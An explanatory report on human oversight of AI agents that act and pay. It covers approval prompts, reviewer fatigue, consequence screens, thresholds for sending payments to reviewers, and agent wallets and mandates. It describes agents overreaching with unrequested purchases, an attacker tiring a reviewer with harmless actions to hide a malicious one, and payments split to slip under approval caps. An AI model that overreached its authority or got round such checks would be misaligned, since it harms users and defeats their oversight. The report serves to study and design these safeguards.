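Spending was harder to control with one rule, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for, and "do it automatically" would have let the agent buy the insurance and the lounge pass too. A rule that allowed only rides up to $40 would have permitted the ride and blocked the other two purchases. Some real payment systems let users set such limits in advance.

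Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions and ask the user to confirm them. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow future ones automatically. That is sensible for messages to a colleague, but Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating approvals as preferences also applies, since most people in the rules group who got the insurance prompt approved it.

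Shimizu and colleagues tried learning each person's limits from deliberate answers instead. Given 30 to 40 answers from one person, their model typically correctly predicted 79% of that person's other answers about whether the agent could buy automatically. This is a modest success, since always predicting "no" would have been right roughly two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also wrote each person's limits as a short list of rules and gave it to 16 language models. With the list, all 16 made fewer purchases the person wouldn't have allowed. GPT-5.5, for example, bought automatically in 51% of such cases without the list and 17% with it. The rules came from the same cases used to test the models, so this is evidence that models follow written limits fairly well, but not that the limits would suit new purchases.

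Even a "never" rule works only if the software correctly identifies which actions the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools into categories from their names and descriptions. If users had blocked each category in turn, the model would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Yan avoided this problem in the experiment by fixing the categories beforehand, but a real agent might classify a tool that spends money as harmless.

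### Do more prompts mean less review?

The group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so the experiment doesn't support a simple claim that more prompts mean less review. People who were asked to approve every action also showed no clear sign of becoming less careful during the day. They approved 35% of the overreach in the afternoon and 29% in the evening, although the actions were different.

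This is weak evidence against approval fatigue, however. The session took about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts, whereas in Anthropic's test of coding agents, the lowest rejection rate came after 50 or more prompts. Yan also didn't vary the number of prompts within any of the three designs. The groups differed in their instructions, in when they made decisions and in which actions they saw, so the number of prompts can't explain the results on its own.

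The model-screening group is a small test of the prevalence effect. Screening raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. That should have made people more suspicious, but they blocked slightly less. However, overreach was common in both groups, and an agent that overreached once in 500 actions would be a much harder test.

Other studies cover parts of the question:

- Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, varied when agents asked 48 people to confirm their work. Checks during a task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment measured speed and preference, not how many unwanted actions people stopped.
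- *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which Yan cites on approval fatigue, finds that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. This comes from a mathematical model in which reviewers tire, not from observing people.
- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval of AI agents' code rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience. But they also took longer to respond, so the increase isn't clear evidence of careless review.

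A direct test would give one group 18 prompts and another 180, with the same design and proportion of overreach. It should also use participants' own money. If buying a lounge pass took $25 from their payment, fewer people would probably approve it, and the differences between the three designs might change too.

### Screens that show the consequence

Each of Yan's prompts described one action, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user limits a trip to $500. The agent books a room for $420 and then asks to pay a $95 deposit for dinner. The deposit looks reasonable on its own, but a *consequence screen* would show that it brings the total to $515, which is $15 over the limit.

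Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with files and other data in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, but the file contains information that the user said must never be sent out. Their screen restates the user's instructions, shows the exact action and its combined effect with the earlier steps, and links each claim to evidence.

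Eighty volunteers made 960 approval decisions, with 20 people using each of four screens. Half of the requests were malicious. People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests on the most basic screen, 43.3% on a second version, 32.5% on a screen with a full chronological log, and 24.2% on the consequence screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence in any form. With the consequence screen instead of the log, people made ten fewer bad approvals out of 120. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also understood the requests better and decided faster with the consequence screen. However, it brought no improvement when a violation depended on several intermediate steps, which is where a summary should be most useful.

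The same software blocked most violations without human help. With one of the two agents tested, the number of malicious runs that caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to six out of 120, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. When some records of the agent's activity were missing, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate runs completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating clearly what evidence is missing.

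In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) tested a clearer approval screen for cryptocurrency wallets, the apps people use to hold and send digital money. Ordinary wallets often show requests as technical data. The new screen explained in plain language what approving a request would do, for example let an app spend up to 100 units of a currency, and added a coloured risk label.

| Request | Approved on the ordinary screen | Approved on the new screen |
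| --- | --- | --- |
| Log in to a marketplace (low risk) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (low risk) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Let an app spend an unlimited amount | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

People approved more of the safe requests and fewer of the dangerous ones, so the screen did more than make them cautious. But many participants said they relied on the risk label, and the experiment didn't test the plain-language description without the label. The figures also need checking, because Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

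A clear summary can also mislead if it is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work made people more confident, especially when their judgement was wrong. The display's green ticks may have contributed, because they also appeared beside requirements that the system had wrongly marked as met. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing consequence screens with deliberately false or incomplete summaries to see whether reviewers notice.

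## Calculating how many payments to send to a reviewer

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts each, too few to establish how many requests a person can handle. A company still has to set an approval threshold. It can start by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

A company should review a payment when

p × s × A × r > c

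where:

- p is the chance that the payment is wrong or fraudulent
- s is the share of the loss that the company couldn't recover
- A is the amount
- r is the chance that the reviewer catches the problem
- c is the cost of the review and the delay.

Dividing both sides by p × s × r gives the smallest amount worth reviewing. With p = 0.001, s = 1, r = 0.8 and c = $5, that is 5 / 0.0008, or $6,250. Changing one value at a time has large effects:

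| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | $6,250 |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of problems | $25,000 |
| The company can recover half of any loss | $12,500 |
| A risk score raises the chance of fraud to 1% | $625 |

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler version, in which a bank investigates a payment whenever p is greater than the cost of investigating divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. Letting the payment through would lose €100 on average, so the bank should investigate even though the payment is probably legitimate. This version assumes that the bank recovers nothing and that an investigation always finds the truth (s = 1 and r = 1).

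Höppner and colleagues also point out that p has to be a true probability. Of the payments a model rates at 1%, about one in 100 should turn out to be fraudulent. Many fraud scores only rank payments from least to most suspicious, so a company can't use them directly in the formula.

The average fraud rate isn't much use either. *PixSim* reports that Brazilian banks confirmed about 0.0056% of instant payments as fraudulent in 2025, and that the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the confirmed losses. If a review cost R$5 and caught 80% of frauds, these rates would justify reviewing only payments above about R$123,000, but the average payment is R$414. A score that identified payments with a 1% chance of fraud would lower the threshold for those payments to about R$690.

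The cost c should include the cost of refusing legitimate payments by mistake. *PixSim* assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review, and that each refusal costs R$50 plus 2% of the amount. For a payment of R$1,000, this adds about R$2.10 to the cost of every review.

The value of r is the hardest to guess. If payment approvers did as badly as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the threshold would rise from $6,250 to about $29,000 early in a session and $100,000 after 50 or more prompts.

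### How a lower threshold weakens review

The formula treats r as fixed, but r may fall when reviewers get more payments. If a company lowers its threshold to catch more errors, its reviewers have more payments to check and may check each one less carefully. That would make each review less valuable and the lower threshold harder to justify.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, Emre Turan gives a simple model of a tiring reviewer. The reviewer catches every problem in the first C items, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching a problem falls by 0.02 with each item until it reaches 0.2. For the nth item,

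r = 1 if n ≤ C, and otherwise r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2.

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 98% of problems at the 26th item, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th on. The average is 79% over 60 items and 56% over 100.

Suppose that 100 payments a day exceed $6,250, 75 exceed $7,400 and 60 exceed $9,000. A company that assumes its reviewer catches 80% of the problems (r = 0.8) sets its threshold at $6,250 and sends the reviewer 100 payments a day. It then measures r at 0.56 and raises the threshold to about $9,000. With 60 payments a day to review, r rises to 0.79, which seems to justify lowering the threshold to about $6,300. The threshold and r are consistent with each other only at about $7,400, where the reviewer gets 75 payments a day and catches 67% of the problems.

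Even $7,400 is probably too low, because the formula includes what a review saves on that payment but not how it tires the reviewer for later ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for a similar effect among social-media posts that wait for human review. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected benefit exceeds the delay it would cause to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. They argue that fixed thresholds overload reviewers at busy times and leave them with too little to do at quiet ones. A payment company could do the same by raising c as the queue grows.

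If more payments meet the test for review than reviewers can check carefully, the company has a good argument for hiring more reviewers. U.S. Bank no longer had this argument after it capped its alerts and stopped testing transactions that fell below the alert threshold.

### Reviewing the riskiest payments first

How much harm extra reviews do depends on their order. Suppose a company has 200 payments a day and one reviewer with C = 25. The 50 riskiest payments contain 80% of the bad ones, and the bad ones are spread evenly within each group. These are the shares of bad payments that the reviewer would catch:

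| Payments reviewed | In order of arrival | Riskiest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 riskiest | 40% | 40% |
| 50 riskiest | 70% | 70% |
| 100 riskiest | 48% | 71% |
| All 200 | 38% | 74% |

The 50 riskiest payments include 80% of all bad payments. A reviewer who checks only those 50 catches 87% of the bad ones among them, or about 70% of all bad payments. If the reviewer checks 200 payments in random order, the average catch rate falls to 38%. If the reviewer checks the riskiest 50 first, those reviews still catch 70% of all bad payments, and the other 150 add 4 percentage points.

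In this model, sending the reviewer more payments does harm only when the reviewer can't see the riskiest ones first. Adding payments to the end of a sorted queue doesn't affect how carefully the reviewer checks the earlier ones.

The extra reviews may still not be worth their cost. Suppose the 200 payments contain, on average, one bad payment of $10,000. At $5 each, the first 50 reviews cost $250 and save about $6,960, while the other 150 cost $750 and save about $430.

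Companies can easily sort a weekly supplier run, since all the payments are ready at once. They should rank the payments by expected loss, p × s × A, so that a doubtful $50 invoice doesn't come before a slightly unusual payment of $500,000. Sorting is much harder when payments need an answer on arrival. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious instant payment for only 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night. In *PixSim*, a held payment goes through automatically if no analyst has reached it by then. Matching analysts' shifts to the busiest hours cut the share of alerts that expired this way from 52% to 2% in the simulation, with the same total working hours.

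The advantage of sorting also depends on how good the risk score is. If the score is no better than chance, "riskiest first" is a random order. Turan's model also does not include the possibility that a reviewer who sees 200 payments waiting may hurry from the start.

### Results for coding agents

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. Software scored each action's risk, allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

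| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | If the reviewer saw everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, reviewing all the actions was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. A perfect ranking would have reversed this result. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 had seen all 83 dangerous actions first, the same formula gives about 37% getting through, compared with 42% at the best threshold. The risk scores were too weak to allow this, because sending the reviewer every dangerous action meant sending nearly every safe one too.

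In another simulation, an attacker tired the reviewer with many harmless actions to hide a malicious one. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A thief could similarly send a batch of small, odd-looking payments before a large one, though ranking by expected loss would put the large payment first.

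Turan assumed the fatigue curve and describes the findings as a reason to run a human study. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but the results of Anthropic's test were far worse than that. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas bad payments are rare.

Turan was the only person who labelled the actions. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label them in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The model labelled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Agreement between the roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models may disagree more or less than people do, so this is weak evidence about human reviewers.

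### Does the model apply to bank fraud?

Turan thinks the framework doesn't apply to bank fraud, because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. It can then compare its software with its analysts and use whichever predicts better.

The exclusion is too broad. Learning the truth later helps a bank measure r, but it doesn't make tired analysts more attentive or increase their number.

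Limited capacity alone can make a middle threshold best, even if nobody gets tired. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, tested this on about 724,000 card transactions from 2016, of which 1.6% were fraudulent. A model scored each transaction from 1 to 99. The simulated bank could process 500 alerts a day and dropped the rest. Net savings are the value of the fraud it stopped minus the fraud it missed:

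| Score needed for an alert | Net savings, October to December |
| --- | --- |
| 56 | $272,000 |
| 60 | $317,000 |
| 66 | $256,000 |
| Changed every hour by a learning program | $334,000 |

A low threshold let alerts on legitimate transactions use up the day's capacity before some of the frauds arrived, while a high one flagged too few frauds. The learning program did about 5% better than the best fixed threshold by using stricter cutoffs early and late in the day and looser ones during business hours.

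The order of review is again part of the problem, because the simulated bank handled alerts as they arrived. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) reports that when a bank has a limited number of investigators, ranking cases against each other works better than classifying each one separately.

It can also take a long time to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. In one real card-fraud system, staff blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that confirming a suspected problem with a risk model can take six months or longer. By then, thieves may have changed their methods.

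Some payment decisions are never clearly judged right or wrong. People at a company may disagree about whether an agent should have bought a $2,000 software licence, and customers sometimes dispute whether a purchase was a scam or just a bad deal.

Turan's advice to use the better predictor also leaves out the option of dividing payments between software and analysts. If the two make mistakes on different payments, a bank can do better by dividing the work than by giving all of it to either one.

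### Software that chooses the reviewer

Methods for dividing decisions between software and people are called *learning to defer*. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed one for fraud teams, called DeCCaF. It works in three steps:

1. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a case like this one.
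3. A solver assigns the whole batch to the analysts and the first model, choosing the division with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their daily limit.

The second step needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most banks have. Earlier methods generally assumed that every analyst had judged every case.

Alves and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the alerts. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest applicant. With a missed fraud counted as 1, errors had these costs:

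| Who decided | Cost per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody, with every alert rejected | 4.79 |
| The model alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by an earlier deferral method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the earlier method in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. But the researchers designed their simulated analysts to be good enough to be worth consulting, so the test can't show that a real team would improve on the model.

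DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst gets but assumes that accuracy stays constant up to the limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already handled and accounts for how each new one will affect later decisions. It might let software decide an easy case so that the reviewer is less tired for a harder one.

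The accuracy of FALCON's simulated reviewers rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one set of tests, they began at 70% to 90% accuracy and could fall to between 40% and 50%. They recover fully overnight.

The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They averaged its accuracy over every division of work, from all human to all software. On everyday objects, it scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best competing method. Its lead on the other three sets was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. FALCON's lead on everyday objects was about 2.5 points when reviewers barely tired and more than 4 points when they tired at a normal or rapid rate.

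FALCON also did best when the simulated reviewers followed a curve from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a much gentler decline than Turan's. No real reviewer worked with FALCON. It also treats every case as equally tiring, although a payment to a familiar supplier probably takes less effort to check than a complicated loan repayment.

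### Measuring the reviewer's accuracy

Some reviewers don't seem to tire in the way these models assume. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts detected didn't fall over 200 consecutive cases. Their time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss 80% of cancers from the 65th case onward.

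These experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, which many payment reviewers can't do. A Norwegian study of mammogram readers did find a small decline of about 5% in cancers detected over 100 cases. The right values for C and the slope therefore depend heavily on the work, and a company can't simply copy them from another field.

The English study is a good template for measuring r. Two experts read each batch, and in half the trial they worked through it in opposite orders. The same mammogram could therefore come early for one expert and late for the other, which separates the effect of tiredness from the difficulty of the case. The researchers also followed the women for three years to find cancers that screening had missed. A company with two approvers could likewise reverse the queue for one of them. To fit r, it would need to record:

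- whether reviewers caught known errors that the company had planted at random points in the queue, with separate results for each type of error
- each payment's position in the queue, the time since the reviewer's last break and the time spent on it
- how many payments the reviewer received that day, which the company should vary at random
- what later happened to the payments that reviewers released.

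If reviewers catch about 80% of planted errors, 60 planted errors in one part of the queue would be enough to measure r to within about 10 percentage points. Four parts would need 240, which ten reviewers who each saw two a day would get through in 12 working days. This would give an average for the team, but a curve for each person would take much longer.

To estimate p, a company also has to audit a random sample of the payments that nobody would otherwise review, much as in below-the-line testing. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculated how much work these audits add. In tests on past data, assuming fraud patterns stayed the same, Deng's method could automate 81% of decisions on one set of cryptocurrency transactions. That left 19% for analysts, but the audits raised their total workload to 43%. Fewer audits would have saved work at first but delayed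 the evidence needed to automate decisions safely.

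## AI agents that pay: ChatGPT Wallet, advance mandates and company approval rules

A company can rank its payments, divide them among reviewers and plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice them, but a person who sends an AI agent shopping is usually the only reviewer. OpenAI and Stripe both launched wallets for AI agents in 2026, and both at first asked users to approve every purchase. Google's payment protocol also lets users sign limits in advance, and companies can set approval rules and budgets for their own agents.

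### ChatGPT Wallet: a check before every purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It works through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and is open to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who are at least 18. They need an eligible US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card, which they add to the wallet once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works. Suppose a user asks a dot to replace a broken kettle:

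1. The dot finds a kettle and goes to the shop's checkout.
2. The user reviews the item, the total and the card, and can choose a different card.
3. The user approves with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.
4. The card network issues a *payment token*, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
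5. The shop charges the token. Neither the shop nor the dot sees the real card details.

The token protects the card details from theft, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from picking the wrong kettle or a shop from adding $15 for delivery. The user has to read the screen to catch those problems. The security check resembles the strong customer authentication that EU law requires for many payments.

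OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents make purchases without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa expects a similar shift. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa thinks most agent purchases will at first require a tap on a notification, and that its executive Forestell invited people to "imagine you do that a thousand times". A thousand good purchases would give someone a fair reason to trust an agent, but approving them all could also teach that person to tap without looking.

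### Stripe's Link wallet for agents

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase, while preserving card rewards and protections. Stripe had already offered most of this combination in April 2026, when it launched a wallet for agents in Link, its service for storing shoppers' payment details. According to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent received a one-time card number or a token instead of the real card details, and the user had to review every request. The two wallets do differ on rewards, because Stripe sometimes makes the purchase through a separate payment method, and the user then gets none of the original card's benefits.

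The agent first creates a *spend request*, which is a request for the customer's approval to spend a certain amount at a certain seller. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* gives the current rules, which apply to customers in the United States and Canada. The customer has 30 minutes to respond before the request expires. If the price rises after the customer approves, the agent must ask again and show the new total. For example, if a customer approves $120 for running shoes and the shop adds $11 for delivery, the agent needs a second approval for $131.

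The weak point is the description the customer reads, because the agent writes it. The description must be at least 100 characters long and explain what the agent is buying and why, but an itemised list is optional. An agent that has misunderstood the task will describe the wrong purchase as if it were the right one, and a persuasive explanation could make the error harder to spot. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code for a similar reason. Link itself identifies the seller when the shop accepts certain tokens, but for an ordinary card form the agent also supplies the seller's name and web address. Showing customers details taken directly from the shop's checkout would let them check the agent's description independently.

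At launch, Stripe said it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Its pages conflict on whether it has done so. The product page, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*, offers the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But the support page says Link requires a fingerprint or face check for each purchase and does not accept a password instead. A user would need to make a small test purchase to find out which is right.

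The number of agents using Link rose from about 70 in September 2026 to about 200 by mid-October, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*. They include Grok Bot and Meta's assistant Muse.

### Signed limits in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for proving what a user allowed an agent to buy. Each signed permission is called a *mandate*. A *closed mandate* covers one exact purchase, while an *open mandate* sets limits within which the agent may buy without asking again.

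The signatures are digital. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and the signature stops matching if anybody alters the document. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, each purchase needs two mandates:

- The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent is buying. The shop checks it.
- The *payment mandate* covers the payment. The firm that supplies the card credentials checks it, along with the card network if one is involved.

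According to the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the first mandate protects the business and the second protects the funds. Both contain a fingerprint of the checkout that the shop signed, so an agent can't use approval for a $40 kettle to pay for a $400 coffee machine.

When the user is present, the process is much like ChatGPT Wallet's. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout with the items and price. The user sees the purchase on a *trusted surface*, AP2's term for a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. The user authenticates, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. The credentials firm checks the payment mandate and issues a token, and the shop confirms that the cart hasn't changed before it charges the token. According to AP2, a traditional online checkout can often do the same job.

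The protocol is more useful when the user is absent. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes this case step by step:

1. The agent turns the user's request into limits.
2. The user reviews the limits on the trusted surface and signs two open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. These name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves, and the agent shops.
4. When it finds something suitable, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key.
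5. The shop and the credentials firm compare the purchase with the user's limits. If it fits, the payment goes through.

Ordinary code must make the comparison in the fifth step, so no language model decides whether $158 is close enough to $150. If a limit remains unresolved, the shop or the credentials firm can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase, so the user gets prompts only for exceptions.

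A valid signature on an open mandate proves that someone with the right key approved those exact limits. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents. The signature then proves that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature if the two end up in a dispute.

A signature cannot prove that the user read the limits. Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that it also cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in their interest. AP2 leaves others to decide how to use the records to settle a dispute. According to AP2, work on the standard is continuing in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

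### Buying a ticket for at most $150

Suppose a user wants one ticket to a concert on 14 March, for no more than $150, and wants the agent to stop looking after 31 January. The user signs open mandates with these limits and goes to bed. Here is what the limits would catch:

| What goes wrong | Do the limits catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| The ticket costs $165 | Yes |
| The ticket costs $140 and the fee is $18 | Yes, if the limit covers the total |
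| The agent finds a ticket on 2 February | Yes, because the mandates have expired |
| Another agent copies the mandates | Yes, because it lacks the right key |
| The agent picks the concert on 15 March | Yes, if the mandate names the date of the concert |
| The agent wrote 15 March in the mandate | Only if the user notices before signing |
| A pillar blocks the view, or the ticket is non-refundable | Only if the mandate covers it and the shop's data reveal it |
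| Another shop sells the same ticket for $90 | No |
| A friend has already bought the user a ticket | No |

Limits work well for anything software can check by comparing numbers or matching names, but they don't help much with things the user never thought to mention. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight which meets every condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Few travellers would write a rule against such a booking, though any of them would know it was a bad idea.

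AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so a user could add "no connection under two hours" or "refundable only". Each addition closes one gap but makes the mandate longer. The user also has to read the mandate more carefully than a prompt for a single purchase, because an error in it can affect everything the agent buys. Such a mandate is still much firmer than the "ask me first" rules that most people chose in Yan's experiment.

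An agent could also mistakenly try to buy two tickets by using the same mandate at two shops. AP2 forbids agents from presenting a mandate again until they receive a rejection for the first attempt. That rule relies on the agent to follow it, so the credentials firm would also need to track which mandates an agent has already used.

### Approval rules for a company's agents

Companies can already put their agents under a form of dual control. In Stripe's system, a company gives its agent an *agent-tagged key*, a credential that marks every request as coming from software. An administrator then writes rules about which requests need a person. Take an online shop whose support agent issues refunds, with a rule that any refund above $200 from an agent-tagged key needs a manager's approval. A customer asks for $340 back:

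1. The agent requests the refund, and Stripe holds it and creates an approval request.
2. The agent can attach a reason, such as a customer's complaint.
3. The manager reads the request on the web or in an app and approves or denies it.
4. If the manager approves, Stripe completes the refund automatically. If nobody answers within 14 days, the request expires.

The condition on who is acting lets the shop treat employees and agents differently, so an employee can refund $340 without approval. Stripe also lets a company require approval when an agent sends money out of the company's account or converts currency, but it doesn't offer the same rule for employees.

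Stripe also requires approval by default when an agent-tagged key tries to issue a refund, cancel a subscription, convert currency, or make a payout, outbound payment or transfer. This default is sensible because it protects companies that never open the settings page. But a busy support agent could produce dozens of refund requests a day, and the administrator can delete the rule without any evidence of how many bad refunds it stopped. Raising the amount that triggers approval would be better than deleting the rule.

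Reviewers get emails about requests only if the company names them individually, so a rule that assigns everyone with the "Administrator" role may leave requests waiting unseen. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so a company apparently can't require approval for refunds above $200 and also block refunds above $5,000.

### Splitting a purchase

Splitting a payment defeats approval rules based on the size of each payment. The shop's agent could issue two refunds of $170 instead of one of $340, and neither would go to the manager for approval.

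At least one vendor tells users how to get around a payment cap. Vellum makes AI assistants that pay through Link, and its *Key Concepts* says that Link caps each request at $500 and advises users to split a larger purchase or complete it themselves. The user still approves each part, and many shops won't accept two cards for one order. But the cap isn't much of a hard block if users can avoid it by splitting the purchase.

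Running totals are the usual answer. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a card with three limits:

| What the agent tries to spend | $5,000 per payment | $8,000 a day | $20,000 in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 at once | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it |
| Three payments of $4,000 in one day | Allows all three | Stops the third | Allows all three |
| $4,000 a day for ten days | Allows all ten | Allows all ten | Stops the sixth |

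The daily and monthly limits cap the loss but don't prevent it. In the second row, $8,000 is spent before the daily limit takes effect, and in the third, $20,000 is spent before the monthly limit does. Each limit also applies to only one card. Five agents with a card each could spend $100,000 in 30 days, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

Link has limits of all three kinds, and an agent can look up how much remains under each before it makes a request. This keeps the agent from asking the customer to approve a payment that will fail. It also shows the agent the largest payment the limits allow.

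### Cards with budgets

A company that wants fewer prompts can give each agent its own card. Stripe's Issuing for agents lets a business set permissions on each card, add fraud checks when the agent tries to pay, and watch the spending as it happens. Mastercard has announced a similar idea, using the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch campaign. The owner approves the campaign instead of each advertisement.

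Fireblocks, which provides infrastructure for digital currencies, lists four controls for companies with many agents: a limit per purchase, a budget, a list of approved vendors, and human approval for large amounts. The agent never holds the keys that release money and doesn't enforce the limits itself. This separation is essential because an agent that has misread an instruction or been manipulated by a hostile web page can't be relied on to enforce its own budget.

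A purchase can fit the budget without being one the company wanted. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) considers a company that has approved a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller, a payment to that seller fits the card's limit but falls outside the approval. The quote might be a bargain or a fraud. A list of approved vendors would stop the payment, but it would also stop some good deals.

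Card purchases by agents could also bypass checks that companies already use. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they require two approvals, or a call back to confirm, for outgoing payments. A supplier's invoice would go through those checks, but an agent's card payment to the same supplier may not, unless the company builds an equivalent check into the card.

### Shops and banks that refuse agents

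Some businesses are blocking AI agents. United Airlines said on 11 November 2026, two days before the launch of ChatGPT Wallet, that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Charles Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents too, according to Constantin.

Goodwin notes that financial institutions can reduce their legal exposure by restricting or forbidding AI agents' use of the cards and accounts they issue.

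Other refusals are accidental. OpenAI warns that some websites may block its agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems can flag an agent's legitimate purchase as fraud. A shop may therefore cancel a purchase that the user carefully approved. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses and is working with fraud-detection firms such as Forter and Riskified to reduce these false positives.

### Does an agent that keeps asking still help?

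Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, thinks approval of each purchase won't last and shouldn't. She writes that an agent which always needs approval is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". One problem is that the user has to be available. If a concert sells out at three in the morning, a user who is asleep can't approve the purchase before a 30-minute request expires.

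This understates what such an agent does. Finding a suitable kettle, comparing prices and filling in the address take most of the time, and the final tap takes a few seconds. Wagman's example also suggests a reason to keep asking for approval. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and lets the airline's agent remove the checked bags from the deal. Every payment is within the budget, so a spending limit catches none of these mistakes. A prompt showing the flight dates could have let the user catch the most expensive one. The user could more easily overlook the hotel's location and the missing bags, since a screen with the items, the total and the card may not mention either.

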